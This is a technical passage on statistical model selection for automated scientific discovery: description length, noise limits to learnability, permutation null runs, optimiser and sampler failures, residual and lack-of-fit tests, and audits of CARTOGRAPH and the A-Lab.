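A complexity penalty needs some justification, or a team could adjust it until their preferred equation wins. Description length provides one by measuring how long a message must be to send the readings to a colleague using a given model. The message states the model, then the corrections that turn the model's values into the actual readings. A complicated model takes longer to state, and one that fits poorly needs longer corrections. The best model is the one with the shortest total message.

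In an efficient code, something with probability p takes −ln p units to state, so that common things get short codes. The description length of a model form m for data D is therefore

L(m) = −ln p(D|m) − ln p(m).

The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The prior, p(m), is the probability of the form before anyone has seen the data. p(D|m) is the probability of the data under that form, averaged over all plausible values of its constants. Averaging penalises flexible forms, since a formula with many constants may fit very well at one setting of those constants and badly at nearly all others.

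That average is hard to calculate exactly. If the fit is good only near the best values of the constants, and if the prior for the constants is roughly flat there, then

L(m) ≈ BIC/2 − ln p(m),

where BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, the score that Murphy's agent used. The prior supplies the allowance for the number of candidates that BIC lacks: with 1,000 equally plausible candidates, stating one of them costs ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

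The Bayesian machine scientist derives its prior from how often each operation, such as + or exp, appears in a collection of published formulas. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo concede that this choice is in a sense arbitrary, but point out that everyone can see it. Leaving the prior out is also a choice, because it treats all formulas as equally likely. That puts nearly all the probability on long formulas, which vastly outnumber short ones. The choice of prior matters less as data accumulate, because the evidence from the fit grows with the number of readings while the prior stays the same.

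A difference of d nats between two models corresponds to odds of e^d, so a pass mark of 3 nats over the rival means odds of about 20 to 1.

These odds are too high if the readings look more precise than they are. To find a differential equation, analysts often smooth the readings and estimate rates of change from the smooth curve. Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues found that smoothing hides part of the noise, so the program becomes overconfident and overfits. Their program instead solves each candidate equation numerically and compares the solution with the raw readings. In simulations of two standard population models, this method recovered the true equation at higher noise levels and from fewer readings.

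### The noise level that hides the true law

Even with a sound penalty and a perfect search, the true law may not have the shortest description. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, investigated when this happens. They generated datasets of 25 to 400 points from two formulas with two inputs each, drawing the inputs at random between −2 and 2 and adding Gaussian noise to the results. For each dataset, the Bayesian machine scientist moved through the space of formulas by small random changes, spending more time on formulas with shorter descriptions. The researchers counted the true law as learnable from a dataset if the program found no formula with a shorter description.

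With 100 points from one of the formulas, the true law was always learnable when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 0.6. Above that, other formulas had shorter descriptions than the true law in some of the 40 datasets at each noise level, and in nearly all of them above 2. Trivial formulas, such as a constant, rarely appeared in the sample when the noise was below 2 but made up most of it above about 3.

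At low noise, the formula with the shortest description was the true one, and its error on new data was no larger than the noise, the best possible result. At high noise, the shortest formula was wrong, but its predictions were still about as good as possible because the noise was much larger than the differences between formulas. Predictions were clearly worse than the best possible only at intermediate noise, where the true law could be learned from some datasets but not others. There, quite different formulas can have almost equal description lengths.

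Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also trained small neural networks, with four hidden layers of ten units, on the same data. At high noise the networks predicted as well as the formulas. At low noise their error stopped falling, because a network only approximates the curve between data points, while the true formula gives it exactly. The comparison favoured the formula search because both true formulas came from the program's prior. The researchers also tested a formula from outside the prior.

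They estimated the noise limit by comparing the true law with a constant. Let N be the number of points, k the number of constants in the true law, V the variance of the true law's values over the data, s the standard deviation of the noise, and Δ the number of extra nats needed to state the form of the true law. The true law also has k − 1 more constants, which cost ((k − 1)/2) ln N nats. In return, it shortens the corrections by (N/2) ln(1 + V/s²) nats, because the constant leaves the whole signal in the residuals. The limit is the noise level at which the saving equals the cost. For about 100 points or more, it is approximately

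s = √( N V / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) ).

With a signal variance of 1, three constants and an extra description length of 5 nats, the denominator for 100 points is 10 + 2 × 4.6 = 19.2, and the limit is √(100/19.2), or about 2.3. For 400 points, the limit is √(400/22.0), or about 4.3. Without the approximation, the limits are 2.2 and 4.2. The table shows the balance for 100 points.

| Standard deviation of noise | Nats the true law saves on corrections | Extra nats to state the true law | Shorter description |
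|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.5 | 9.6 | True law |
| 1 | 34.7 | 9.6 | True law |
| 2 | 11.2 | 9.6 | True law |
| 2.5 | 7.4 | 9.6 | Constant |
| 4 | 3.0 | 9.6 | Constant |

Above the limit, the data support a constant better than they support the true law, even if the true law is in the library and the search finds it. A system is then right to return the constant or no model. At the limit, the true law explains about a sixth of the variance with 100 points and about a twentieth with 400, so weak laws need a lot of data. By the same formula, holding out 25 of the 100 points lowers the limit from 2.3 to 2.0.

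The result assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent from reading to reading and equally large everywhere, and that the search can express the true law as a formula. The limit is an upper bound because the calculation considers only two competitors, and a third formula may displace the true law at a lower noise level. The claim that no method can do better applies to methods that use only the data and this prior. If a theory had already made the true form as plausible as a constant, Δ would be zero and the limit for 100 points would rise to 3.3. With a Δ of 20, it would fall to 1.4. Nobody knows Δ or V for an undiscovered law, but a team can put in values for the kind of law it expects and see whether a search is worth running.

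More data raises the limit roughly in proportion to the square root of N, but *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* shows that for many problems about systems that change over time, no algorithm can succeed with more data alone.

Inputs can affect the output even when a program prefers a constant to the true law. Guimerà and colleagues ran their two-variable system at noise levels above the limit, with 2,000 readings. The program could not recover the true formulas, but the formulas it sampled still mostly contained the right inputs. The least certain of the true links appeared in 74% of them, and false links were rare. This is one simulated system, and the same paper shows that the information must disappear as the noise grows without limit. When the data reveal the inputs but not the formula, a system could report that one variable affects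 another and decline to give an equation.

### Null runs

Description length relies on assumptions about the noise and the prior. A null run instead measures how good a score the search gets when there is nothing to find.

The team shuffles the outcome column and leaves the inputs alone, so the inputs keep their relations to one another but lose any connection with the outcome. The team then repeats the entire search on the shuffled data, with the same library, running time, tuning and method of choosing the winner, and records the winner's score. After doing this many times, it compares the score from the real data with the scores from the shuffled data.

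Suppose that 3 of 200 shuffled runs match or beat the real score. The p-value is

p = (3 + 1)/(200 + 1) ≈ 0.02.

The added ones count the real run as one of the 201 arrangements, since without a signal the real order is another shuffle. They also prevent a p-value of zero. With 200 runs, the smallest possible value is about 0.005. If 3 of the 200 runs succeed, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%, so a team whose pass mark is 0.01 needs more runs.

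Null runs need only the data meant for the search, so the held-out data stay unused. Because null runs don't use the real pairing of inputs and outcomes, the team can do them before the real search and set its pass mark at the score that only 5% of them reach.

A shuffle test must repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset. Refitting only the winning equation is faster, but it badly understates how often chance produces an equally good fit. In the earlier example with 20 readings, the best of 1,000 useless predictors typically had a correlation of about 0.7. If an analyst shuffles the readings and retests only that predictor, its correlation exceeds 0.69 about once in 1,300 shuffles, so it looks like a real discovery. If the analyst repeats the search across all 1,000 predictors after each shuffle, the best correlation exceeds 0.69 more than half the time.

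Repeating the whole search can take a lot of compute, but 19 runs on shuffled data are enough for a p-value of 0.05 if none scores as well as the real run. These runs can be shorter, but the comparison is fair only if the real run is equally short. For a language-model agent, every run must also start without memory of the others.

A low p-value shows only that the outcome is related to the inputs in some way. The polynomial that approximated the pendulum's sine would easily pass this test. To test for improvement on an existing formula, the team should repeatedly shuffle the formula's residuals, add them back to its predictions, and run the search on the resulting null data. These data contain everything the formula explains and no further pattern, so the runs show how often the search would appear to improve on the formula by chance.

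Ordinary shuffling does not work for time series because it destroys the resemblance between successive readings of, for example, a temperature or a population. Two unrelated series that drift slowly will often rise and fall together for a while. Shuffled series cannot drift, so the null scores come out too low and the real score looks too good. Suppose two unrelated series have 200 readings each, and each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. For judging the correlation between the series, the 200 readings are equivalent to only about 21 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 is then 1.4 standard deviations from zero, which could easily happen by chance, but against shuffled data it appears to be more than 4.

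Several methods remove the signal but keep the drift.

- If there are many separate recordings, the team can pair the inputs of one with the outcome of another. This is usually the safest method, provided that the recordings don't share a common trend.
- With one long recording, it can slide the outcome along by a random amount and move the part that runs off the end back to the beginning. The shift must be longer than the series' memory, and a series with a trend will have a jump at the join.
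- It can cut the outcome into blocks longer than the memory and shuffle the blocks.
- It can split the series into waves of different frequencies, randomise their timing and add them up again. This suits equations in which a variable drives its own rate of change, because the new series has the same correlations over time as a simple linear process driven by noise. The search should score better on the real series only if it contains something more.

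### How much a pass is worth after many tries

Passing a test is evidence that a law is real only to the extent that a false law would have failed. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) express this in *Phantom Evidence* as a likelihood ratio, the chance that a true result looks convincing divided by the chance that a false one does. They argue that the denominator matters most and that people rarely measure it.

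In their illustration, a true result looks convincing 90% of the time and a false one 1 time in 50. A convincing result then favours truth by 0.9/0.02, or 45 to 1. Now suppose that the researcher makes 20 independent tries and reports the best. The chance that at least one false result looks convincing is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 0.33,

or about 1 in 3. The evidence falls to 0.9/0.33, or about 2.7 to 1. After 35 tries, a convincing result is more likely than not even when there is nothing to find.

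If one in eleven such laws is true (prior odds of 1 to 10), a pass on a single try raises the probability that the law is true to 82%, but a pass by the best of 20 tries raises it only to 21%. Both reports would show the same equation and score, so the reader needs to know the number of tries.

The figures are illustrative. Real tries overlap, so 20 runs of a similar search may count as only a few independent ones. The calculation also keeps the chance that a true law looks convincing at 90%, although 20 tries would raise that chance too. Raising it to 100% improves the ratio only to 3 to 1. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring the false-alarm rate by running the whole analysis, including the selection, on data without a signal, as a null run does.

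Their argument also helps with choosing a test. They discuss programs that use brain activity to reconstruct what a person is seeing. If a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, realism favours the genuine one by only 1.06 to 1. If the test is instead to pick out the true image from 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, a ratio of 90 to 1. Low training error, like realism, is weak evidence, because a long enough formula will fit the training data closely whether or not there is a law.

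## Telling a failed fit from a set of models that are all wrong

If a search ends and no equation meets the pass mark, the library may hold no adequate model, or it may hold one for which the fitting routine found the wrong constants. In the second case, reporting that no model exists would be wrong, and enlarging the library would not help. A system should therefore check the fitting first, since every later test relies on it.

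### How a good equation gets a bad score

A fitting routine starts from initial values for the constants, computes the gradient (how steeply the error changes with each constant) and moves downhill. It stops when the gradient is close to zero or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps. If the constants only multiply terms, as in SINDy, the error has a single lowest point and least squares finds it directly. If the constants are inside a sine, an exponential or a power, the error can have many separate valleys and plateaus. The gradient is close to zero at the bottom of every valley and all over a plateau, so the routine can stop at constants that fit poorly and still report success.

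A sine wave shows how severe this can be. Suppose a recording lasts 100 seconds and the wave's frequency is between 0 and 10 radians per second. Even if the program finds the best amplitude and phase for every frequency it tries, the error falls steadily toward the true frequency only within about 2π/100 = 0.063 radians per second on either side. A single random start has about a 1 in 80 chance of landing in that window. The chance that at least one start lands there is 22% with 20 starts and 92% with 200. A longer recording makes the window narrower, so more data can make the right equation harder to fit.

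In *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often poor fitting changes the course of a search. They studied LLM-SR, a program in which a language model proposes equations and a standard optimiser sets the constants, on 129 problems. Afterwards, they used a more careful routine to refit each discarded equation and the equation that had been the best at that point in the search. On average, 22% of the discarded equations then had a lower error than the one the program had kept. The average share was 48% in materials science and 6% in physics, and the share in the worst single run was 66%.

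The figure of nearly a quarter may overstate how often the program threw away the true law. The comparison used error alone and counted any improvement, however small, so some of the discarded equations may have had lower error only because they were more flexible. Wang and colleagues tested the damage more directly by building the careful routine into the search. LLM-SR then found the correct form for 16 of the 129 problems, up from 10. Poor fitting had made it miss some real discoveries, but most of its failures had other causes.

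The careful routine, SAGE-Fit, differs from a standard one in two main ways. For an equation such as a sin(bx + c) + d, it uses least squares to calculate the best a and d for each trial b and c, so it searches over two numbers instead of four. It also draws 100 starting points and keeps the eight whose predictions differ most from one another. It compares predictions because starting points with very different constants can describe the same curve, as sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) do, which makes the second start redundant.

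Restarting a standard optimiser is a weaker remedy. Wang and colleagues took 200 equations that had improved the score in real searches and fitted each with four routines. They counted a fit as failed if its error was more than three times the lowest of the four for that equation. A standard optimiser failed on 70% of the equations with one start and 54.5% with several, while SAGE-Fit failed on 9.5%. The true rates may be higher, because all four routines may have missed the best constants for some equations. Ji and colleagues' refits of the failed *Unsatz* investigations showed the same weakness.

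A system can check its fitting routine with simulated data. It takes an equation from the library, picks plausible constants, generates readings at the same points as the real ones, adds noise, and fits the equation to the result. If the routine often fails to find a good fit, then a bad fit to the real data is weak evidence against the equation. If it succeeds in 98 of 100 simulations, optimiser failure is a much less likely explanation for a bad fit to the real data, unless the real constants lie in a region that the simulations did not cover.

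### What a convergence warning can mean

Mixed-effects regression has long had this problem. It is the usual method for grouped data, such as pupils within schools. A simple model gives each school its own average score. A more complex one also gives each school its own slope relating study time to score, and estimates how much the slopes vary between schools and how they correlate with the averages. People often try to fit the complex model with too few schools to support it.

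The most widely used program, the R package lme4, prints a warning if the gradient is still large where the optimiser stopped. Its troubleshooting guide advises the user to refit from the current estimates and to try other optimisers. Comparing the results helps to show what went wrong.

| Result of refitting with several optimisers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Same quality of fit, same constants | The warning was a false alarm |
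| Same quality of fit, different constants | The data do not determine the constants, perhaps because the model is wrong or too complex |
| Different quality of fit | At least some of the optimisers stopped too early |

lme4's *convergence* page calls trying all the available optimisers the "gold standard". That is reasonable for these models, but agreement is weaker evidence for equations with sines and exponentials, where several optimisers can start from the same point and end in the same wrong valley.

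Gradient checks can also raise false alarms. When lme4's developers added new checks, many models that had seemed fine began to produce warnings, although they fitted no worse than before. A later version reduced the problem by dividing the gradient by the curvature of the error surface, which estimates the distance to the minimum. A gradient of 1 with a curvature of 1,000 puts the minimum about 0.001 away, which is close enough for most purposes, while a much smaller gradient of 0.001 with a curvature of 0.00001 puts it about 100 away. In one of lme4's worked examples, the optimiser had simply run out of steps, and the warning disappeared once it had enough to finish.

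A singular-fit warning is different, because the optimiser may have worked perfectly. Suppose six schools have ten pupils each, and scores within a school have a variance of 1. Even if the schools are identical, their averages will vary by chance, with a variance of about 1/10 = 0.1. If the observed variance of the averages is only 0.08, the best estimate of the real variance between schools is 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02. A variance cannot be negative, so the program reports zero and warns that the fit is singular. With six identical schools, this happens more than half the time. Trying other optimisers or running more steps will not change the answer, and the usual response is to remove the term that the data cannot support.

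### Warnings from samplers

Bayesian programs do not look for a single best set of constants. They draw thousands of sets, each in proportion to how plausible it is given the data and the prior. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, in which a chain wanders through the possible values one step at a time. A program normally runs several chains from different starting points and compares them with a number called R-hat. For long chains, its basic form is

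R-hat = √(1 + B/W),

where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. Suppose that four chains each have a variance of 1, and that two settle around 0 and two around 3. The variance of their averages is 3, and R-hat is √4 = 2. If all four explored the same region, it would be close to 1. Stan, a widely used Bayesian program, recommends running at least four chains and fully trusting the result only if R-hat is below 1.01.

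Another warning concerns divergences. Stan proposes each move by simulating a particle rolling over a surface, and a divergence means the simulated path has gone badly off course, usually because the surface curves too sharply for the step size. The chains may then miss that part of the surface altogether.

Either warning can come from the sampler or from the model. In an example on Stan's *diagnose* page, a funnel-shaped distribution fails some checks but passes all of them when written with different variables, so the fault was in how the sampler moved. In *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors*, by contrast, the modeller has left out the prior for one coefficient of a logistic regression, and each of the four chains has more than 400 divergences. If the predictor in such a regression separates the two outcomes perfectly, only a prior stops the coefficient from growing without limit,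 so better sampling cannot fix the problem.

Statisticians disagree about whether to suspect the model or the sampler first. *When MCMC fails* (2021) argues against responding with more computing power, because trouble with the computation often indicates trouble with the model, a pattern known as the folk theorem of statistical computing. A contributor to a Stan forum discussion, *Improve warnings for low ESS*, objects that the sampler may be unable to handle a reasonable model. Both problems occur in practice, so an automated system should rewrite the model in an equivalent form and test it on simulated data before deciding which one caused the failure.

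In *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026), a language-model agent met both kinds of problem while writing Stan models and revising them in response to a held-out score and the sampler's warnings. For data with outliers, the agent proposed a mixture of ordinary readings and much more scattered ones. R-hat rose to 1.52 because the model did not specify which component was the scattered one, so different chains labelled the components differently. Fixing the spread of the second component at 10 solved the problem. On another dataset, the agent tried straight lines joined at breakpoints whose locations were estimated from the data. It dropped this model after getting 282 divergences and an R-hat of 1.63, and kept a simpler version with a breakpoint. The simpler model passed the sampler's checks even though the process that generated the data had no breakpoint.

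*Maybe it's time to let the old ways die* (2019) compares R-hat to the fuel light in a car. The driver needs petrol when the light is on, but should still look at the gauge when it is off.

### Checking the residuals

Once the fitting is sound, the residuals can show whether the best model in the library is good enough. To interpret their size, the team needs to know how noisy the measurements are, and the best way to find out is to repeat some of them under identical conditions. Suppose the repeats have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the team fits a model with five constants to 50 readings. If the model is right, the sum of the squared residuals should be about (50 − 5) × 0.2² = 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. A sum of 3.6 would be nearly five standard deviations too high.

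Residuals of a normal size can still have a pattern. In the Montana wheat field, a standard curve, which cannot bend down, tends to be too low at moderate nitrogen rates and too high at the highest rates. If 20 residuals, ten positive and ten negative, were sorted by nitrogen rate and their signs fell in random order, the sign would typically change about ten times. The chance of two or fewer changes would be about 1 in 9,000, so a block of negative residuals followed by a positive block and another negative block would be strong evidence of misfit. Plots of the residuals against each input and against time can show where the model fails.

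Misfit does not prove that the library is at fault. The team may have underestimated the noise, the outcome may depend on a variable that nobody measured, or the search may have failed even though the library includes the right kinds of term. *LieDiscover* (2026) looks for symmetries of differential equations, transformations that turn one solution into another. In one comparison, it gave a search every function that its rules allowed at once. The search returned no acceptable result for three of the systems, including one for which the library contained the exponential functions it was expected to need. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of solving the problem with such a large library. *Data-driven Discovery of Digital Twins in Biomedical Research* (2025) also notes that a small set of candidate terms may be unable to express the system, while a large one can overwhelm the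 search.

### CARTOGRAPH

Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, built CARTOGRAPH, a program that makes the residual check part of an automated laboratory's routine. It has a library of complete models and a list of possible experiments. After each experiment, it can choose another, declare the question settled, or refuse to accept any model in the library. In the main test of its ability to refuse, the library contained three standard models of how the body absorbs and removes a swallowed drug.

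CARTOGRAPH chooses experiments to resolve what earlier ones left open. Suppose the models disagree about two coefficients, and the experiments so far have determined only their sum. Another experiment that responds only to the sum would not help determine their difference. The program builds a matrix of how the models' predictions diverge as the disputed coefficients change, and finds the directions in which the matrix is close to zero. It then chooses the experiment that should most reduce the uncertainty in those directions. With one unresolved direction, an experiment with information g lowers the variance from v to v/(1 + vg). If v is 4 and g is 2, the variance falls to 4/9.

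In simulations with eight disputed coefficients, this approach picked the best next experiment in 65% of trials, compared with 2% for a simpler rule that looks for the largest disagreement. With the three drug models, there was almost nothing to gain, and the two rules tied in six of seven cases.

The question is resolved when no such directions remain. The experiments can then distinguish between the models in the library, but all of them may still be wrong.

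Refusal depends on a residual ratio, ρ, which is the size of the residuals left by the best-fitting model divided by the size of a few summary features of the data, such as the drug's peak concentration and its final rate of decline. The program also computes the difference in BIC scores between the two best models. If ρ is above a threshold, the program reports that the library is inadequate and withdraws any model it had accepted. If ρ is below the threshold and the BIC difference is large enough, it tentatively accepts the best model. Otherwise it makes no decision. It repeats the check after every experiment and can reverse an earlier decision.

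Anyone who copies the method should change two details. First, the published algorithm stops once no disputes remain, and it tests for this before checking the residuals. If the first experiments settle every dispute, the program never checks the residuals. Second, in the published formula the residuals accumulate over all the readings but the summary features do not, so ρ tends to rise with more data even if the typical residual stays the same. Dividing by the square root of the number of readings would correct this.

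### Three drugs outside the library

Shah and Kartik simulated three drugs that none of the models could describe. The body removed the first at a rate that changed over time, and the second at a rate that reached a maximum at high concentrations. The third passed from the liver back into the gut, where the body absorbed it again. As a control, they used a drug that one of the models could describe, with slightly altered constants. The threshold for ρ was 0.25.

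| Simulated drug | Residual ratio ρ | Gap between the two best models | Thresholds at which the program accepted a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate changes over time | 0.340 | 0.563 | 0.35 |
| Removal reaches a maximum | 0.260 | 0.774 | 0.30, 0.35 |
| Drug returns to the gut | 0.325 | 0.606 | 0.35 |
| Control | 0.134 | 1.300 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 |

For each of the three drugs outside the library, CARTOGRAPH accepted a model in the first rounds and withdrew it after new experiments pushed ρ above 0.25. It accepted the right model for the control at the start and kept it through all five rounds. The peak concentration contributed most to exposing the bad fits, and the time of the peak contributed nothing.

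The withdrawals are the most useful part of the result, because a system that checked its model only once, at the start, would have reported a wrong mechanism in all three cases. But the drug with a maximum removal speed only just exceeded the threshold, with a ratio of 0.260. Shah and Kartik tried four thresholds, and the program refused all three drugs at 0.20 and 0.25, two at 0.30 and none at 0.35. They had set the threshold so that about 95% of fits by an adequate model would fall below it. One control is too few to show whether that rate holds in practice, and a system that repeats the check every round has several chances to raise a false alarm.

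Shah and Kartik also tried a more familiar warning sign, the variance of the best model's predictions, but it stayed below the threshold for all four drugs. Predictive variance measures how much the predictions would change if the constants took other values that fit about as well. When there are plenty of data, few other values fit about as well, even if the model is wrong. For example, someone who fits a straight line to 10,000 points on a gentle curve can estimate the slope very precisely, even though no straight line matches the curve.

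### The unexplained gap

Shah and Kartik's results for the drug test conflict with their stated rule, which required a gap of at least 2.0 before the program accepted a model. The control's gap was 1.3, so the program should have stayed undecided, yet they report that it identified the model. The three other drugs had gaps between 0.56 and 0.77, so the program should not have accepted models for them at any threshold for ρ, but it did when the threshold was high enough. Shah and Kartik do not explain this. They may have used a lower minimum in this test or reported the gaps on a different scale.

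The refusals are sound because they depend only on ρ, but the acceptances are less certain. If the gap of 1.3 is an ordinary difference in BIC, the control's model had only about twice the weight of its nearest rival (e^0.65 ≈ 1.9), which is weak support for naming a mechanism. It is also unclear whether the stated rule would have produced the early acceptances that the program later withdrew.

Even a large gap would not have shown that the library was adequate. Suppose two wrong models have the same number of constants, and one leaves a sum of squared residuals 2% larger than the other. With 1,000 readings, the difference in BIC is 1,000 × ln 1.02, or about 20, which gives the better model about 20,000 times the weight of the other. The gap shows only which model is less wrong, and it grows with the amount of data.

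Shah and Kartik also applied the three drug models to real measurements from a US Environmental Protection Agency database. For 88 of the 96 series, at least one model failed to fit, so they excluded those series. They suggest that these failures show the library is inadequate for many chemicals. That may be true, but a series that one model cannot fit might suit another, and Wang and colleagues' results show how often an optimiser can cause a failed fit. Refitting the 88 series from many starting points, and checking the residuals of the best model for each, would help to show whether the library is inadequate.

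### Auditing the A-Lab

The other test of refusal used claims from a real automated laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixes and heats powders to make new compounds and identifies the products by X-ray diffraction. Each crystalline compound, or phase, produces a characteristic pattern of peaks, and the software looks for a mixture of known and predicted phases that reproduces the measured pattern. The library here is a list of phases, and a claim of success is a claim that the target compound is in the mixture.

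The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. After critics questioned both the identifications and the novelty, the team published an *Author Correction* in 2026. It removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The team also re-analysed the other 40 diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. This confirmed 36 successes and left four inconclusive, so the corrected total is 36 of 57 targets. The correction also explains that "new" meant new to the laboratory's software and not necessarily to science.

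Shah and Kartik used the 40 claims to test a version of their residual check. For each sample, they computed

ρ = √( (R/20)² + (1 − t)² + a² ),

where R measures how badly the calculated pattern fits the measured one, in per cent, t is the target's share of the sample, and a is the share of the largest other phase. With R at 10, a sample with 60% target and 30% of another phase scores 0.71, and one with 40% target and 50% of another phase scores 0.93. They set the threshold at 0.776, the 95th percentile among confirmed successes.

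| Result of the manual re-analysis | Claims | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| Inconclusive | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The check flagged eight of the 40 claims, including all four inconclusive ones. Eight claims picked at random would include all four about once in 1,300 tries, so the score is clearly related to the outcome. But half the flags were false alarms, and four cases are too few for a good estimate of the detection rate. A check that catches only 40% of doubtful claims would still catch four out of four about once in 40 tries, so the 95% interval runs from 40% to 100%. For the false-alarm rate, 4 in 36 gives an interval of about 3% to 26%. The true rate may be higher than this estimate suggests, because the threshold was set using some of the same confirmed claims. When Shah and Kartik resampled those claims, the threshold ranged from about 0.5 to 1.1.

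The audit also probably did not test for an inadequate library. Shah and Kartik report that the quality of the fit, R, flagged none of the four inconclusive claims on its own. The target's share of the sample, used alone, flagged all four, with the same number of false alarms as the full formula. The check therefore worked by picking out samples that contained little of the target. A low share is a sensible reason to ask a person to look again, but it is not evidence that every model in the library fits badly.

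The corrected paper gives a different reason for the doubt about the four compounds. Their diffraction patterns are too similar to those of other known phases for X-ray diffraction alone to show which is present. For the 36 confirmed compounds, Szymanski and colleagues got a satisfactory fit only when they included the target. Fitting each pattern with and without the target tests the claim more directly than ρ does, and software could do it automatically.

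Researchers disagree about what counts as "confirmed". Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, not the ordered compounds that the A-Lab had predicted. Szymanski and colleagues count a partially disordered version of the target as a success, and Shah and Kartik followed them by excluding doubts that concerned only atomic ordering. If Leeman and colleagues are right and the exact structure matters, many of the 32 claims that passed the check were also wrong.

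## Recognising that a variable is missing

A library can be inadequate because it lacks a term, or because nobody measured a variable that affects the outcome. A misfit score such as CARTOGRAPH's residual ratio can rise in both cases, but adding functions to the library can fix only the first.

Residuals and repeated measurements can help to distinguish a missing term from a missing variable. If the residuals vary systematically with the measured inputs, the equation probably lacks a term in those inputs. If identical measured inputs give outputs that differ by more than the measurement noise, no function of those inputs can be right, because a function has only one output for each input.

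### A law with an unmeasured variable

Suppose the true law is y = 2x + z. The experimenter sets x and reads y from a sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody measures z, which is +1 or −1 at random in each run.

The experimenter runs the system twice at x = 3. Half the time, z has the same value in both runs and the readings agree to within the noise. Otherwise, one reading is near 7 and the other near 5. The difference between two noisy readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14, so a gap of 2 is about 14 standard deviations, far too large to be sensor noise. A single pair of repeats has the same z in both runs half the time, but this happens in all of ten pairs only about once in 1,000 experiments.

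The best formula in x alone is 2x, halfway between the two possible outputs. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. A formula whose value lies d above or below 2x has a mean squared error of 1.01 + d². The typical error on new data therefore won't fall below 1, however many formulas in x a search tries.

Here the residuals cluster around +1 and −1 with nothing in between, which suggests that the missing variable is a switch with two positions. A continuous hidden variable would only widen the spread of the residuals.

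Repeats can also disagree when no variable is missing. The experimenter may set x inaccurately, and an error of 0.5 in x moves y by 1. Some systems are inherently random, including 16 of the 80 in *Unsatz*, which are deliberately so. No further measurement would help with these systems, and the right model gives a probability for each outcome.

### How extra inputs hide the problem

Suppose the experimenter's spreadsheet has 20 runs and a column for the run number. The run number has no effect on y, but it is different in every run. A polynomial of degree 19 in the run number can pass through any 20 values of z, so adding it to 2x makes every residual zero, but the polynomial is useless for predicting run 21.

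Including the run number as an input also makes the test with repeats impossible, because no two runs then have identical inputs. A timestamp or a sample label has the same effect. It is therefore better to decide before the search which inputs define a repeat.

The run number is sometimes a proxy for z. If z drifts because a chemical ages, a term in the run number may improve predictions for a while. That is a reason to find out what changed in the laboratory, but not to include the run number in a law.

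Sparse regression can also select irrelevant columns. O'Brien (2024), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics*, added two columns of random numbers to a record of lynx and hare populations. In one example, SINDy's equation for the hares used both columns, with weights of 0.077 and 0.134. When the random columns matched the populations' averages and spreads, 13% to 26% of the possible wrong variables entered the equations, depending on the threshold. For sardine and anchovy catches, the share was over two thirds at every threshold.

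Language models that invent hidden quantities can use them to model the wrong thing. In the tank with two populations, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash submitted four programs with hidden quantities. Ji and colleagues found that the hidden quantities in all four reproduced an uninformative third channel, a delayed copy of the second population, instead of representing the resources that controlled growth.

### The lack-of-fit test

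Statisticians use repeats in a standard test for missing terms, which NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified*, a page of the US standards institute's handbook, sets out in full. Suppose there are n readings at u different settings, with nᵢ readings at setting i. Let ȳᵢ be the average reading at that setting and f(xᵢ) the value from a model with p fitted constants. The test compares two estimates of the noise variance:

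σᵣ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (n − u)

σₘ² = Σᵢ nᵢ (ȳᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / (u − p).

The scatter of repeated measurements around their own averages gives σᵣ², which doesn't depend on any model. The distance between those averages and the model's predictions gives σₘ². If the model is right, the ratio L = σₘ²/σᵣ² follows an F distribution and should be near 1. A ratio well above 1 suggests that a term is missing or wrong.

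In this example, we fit a straight line to four readings at each of x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the line is right, L exceeds 3.3 only 5% of the time. The table gives the expected variances and their ratio in three cases where something is missing.

| True law | How the experimenter got the repeats | σᵣ² | σₘ² | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 0.1x² | Four separate runs | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 2x + z | Four separate runs | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 |
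| 2x + z | One run, four sensor readings | 0.01 | 4.01 | 401 |

The test easily detects the missing squared term. When the variable z is missing and the repeats are separate runs, the test detects nothing, because z scatters the repeats as much as it scatters the averages around the line. A ratio near 1 therefore does not show that the experimenter has measured every variable that matters.

Detecting z requires comparing the repeats with the known noise of the sensor. Analyse-it's *Lack of fit*, a page from a statistics program's manual, describes a chi-squared test of a model's error for use when the noise variance is known. The same test works on the repeats. With sensor noise alone, (n − u)σᵣ²/0.01 should be about 15, and it exceeds 25 only 5% of the time. With z present, it is about 1,500.

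The last row of the table is the most misleading. The experimenter prepared each value of x once and read the sensor four times, so z stayed constant within each group. The repeats agree but the line misses the group averages, so the test suggests a missing term in x. A search would then add terms in x to fit the effects of the five values z happened to take. Stat-Ease's *Understanding Lack of Fit* warns that repeated measurements on one set-up make the noise look too small, and advises checking whether the repeats were independent runs.

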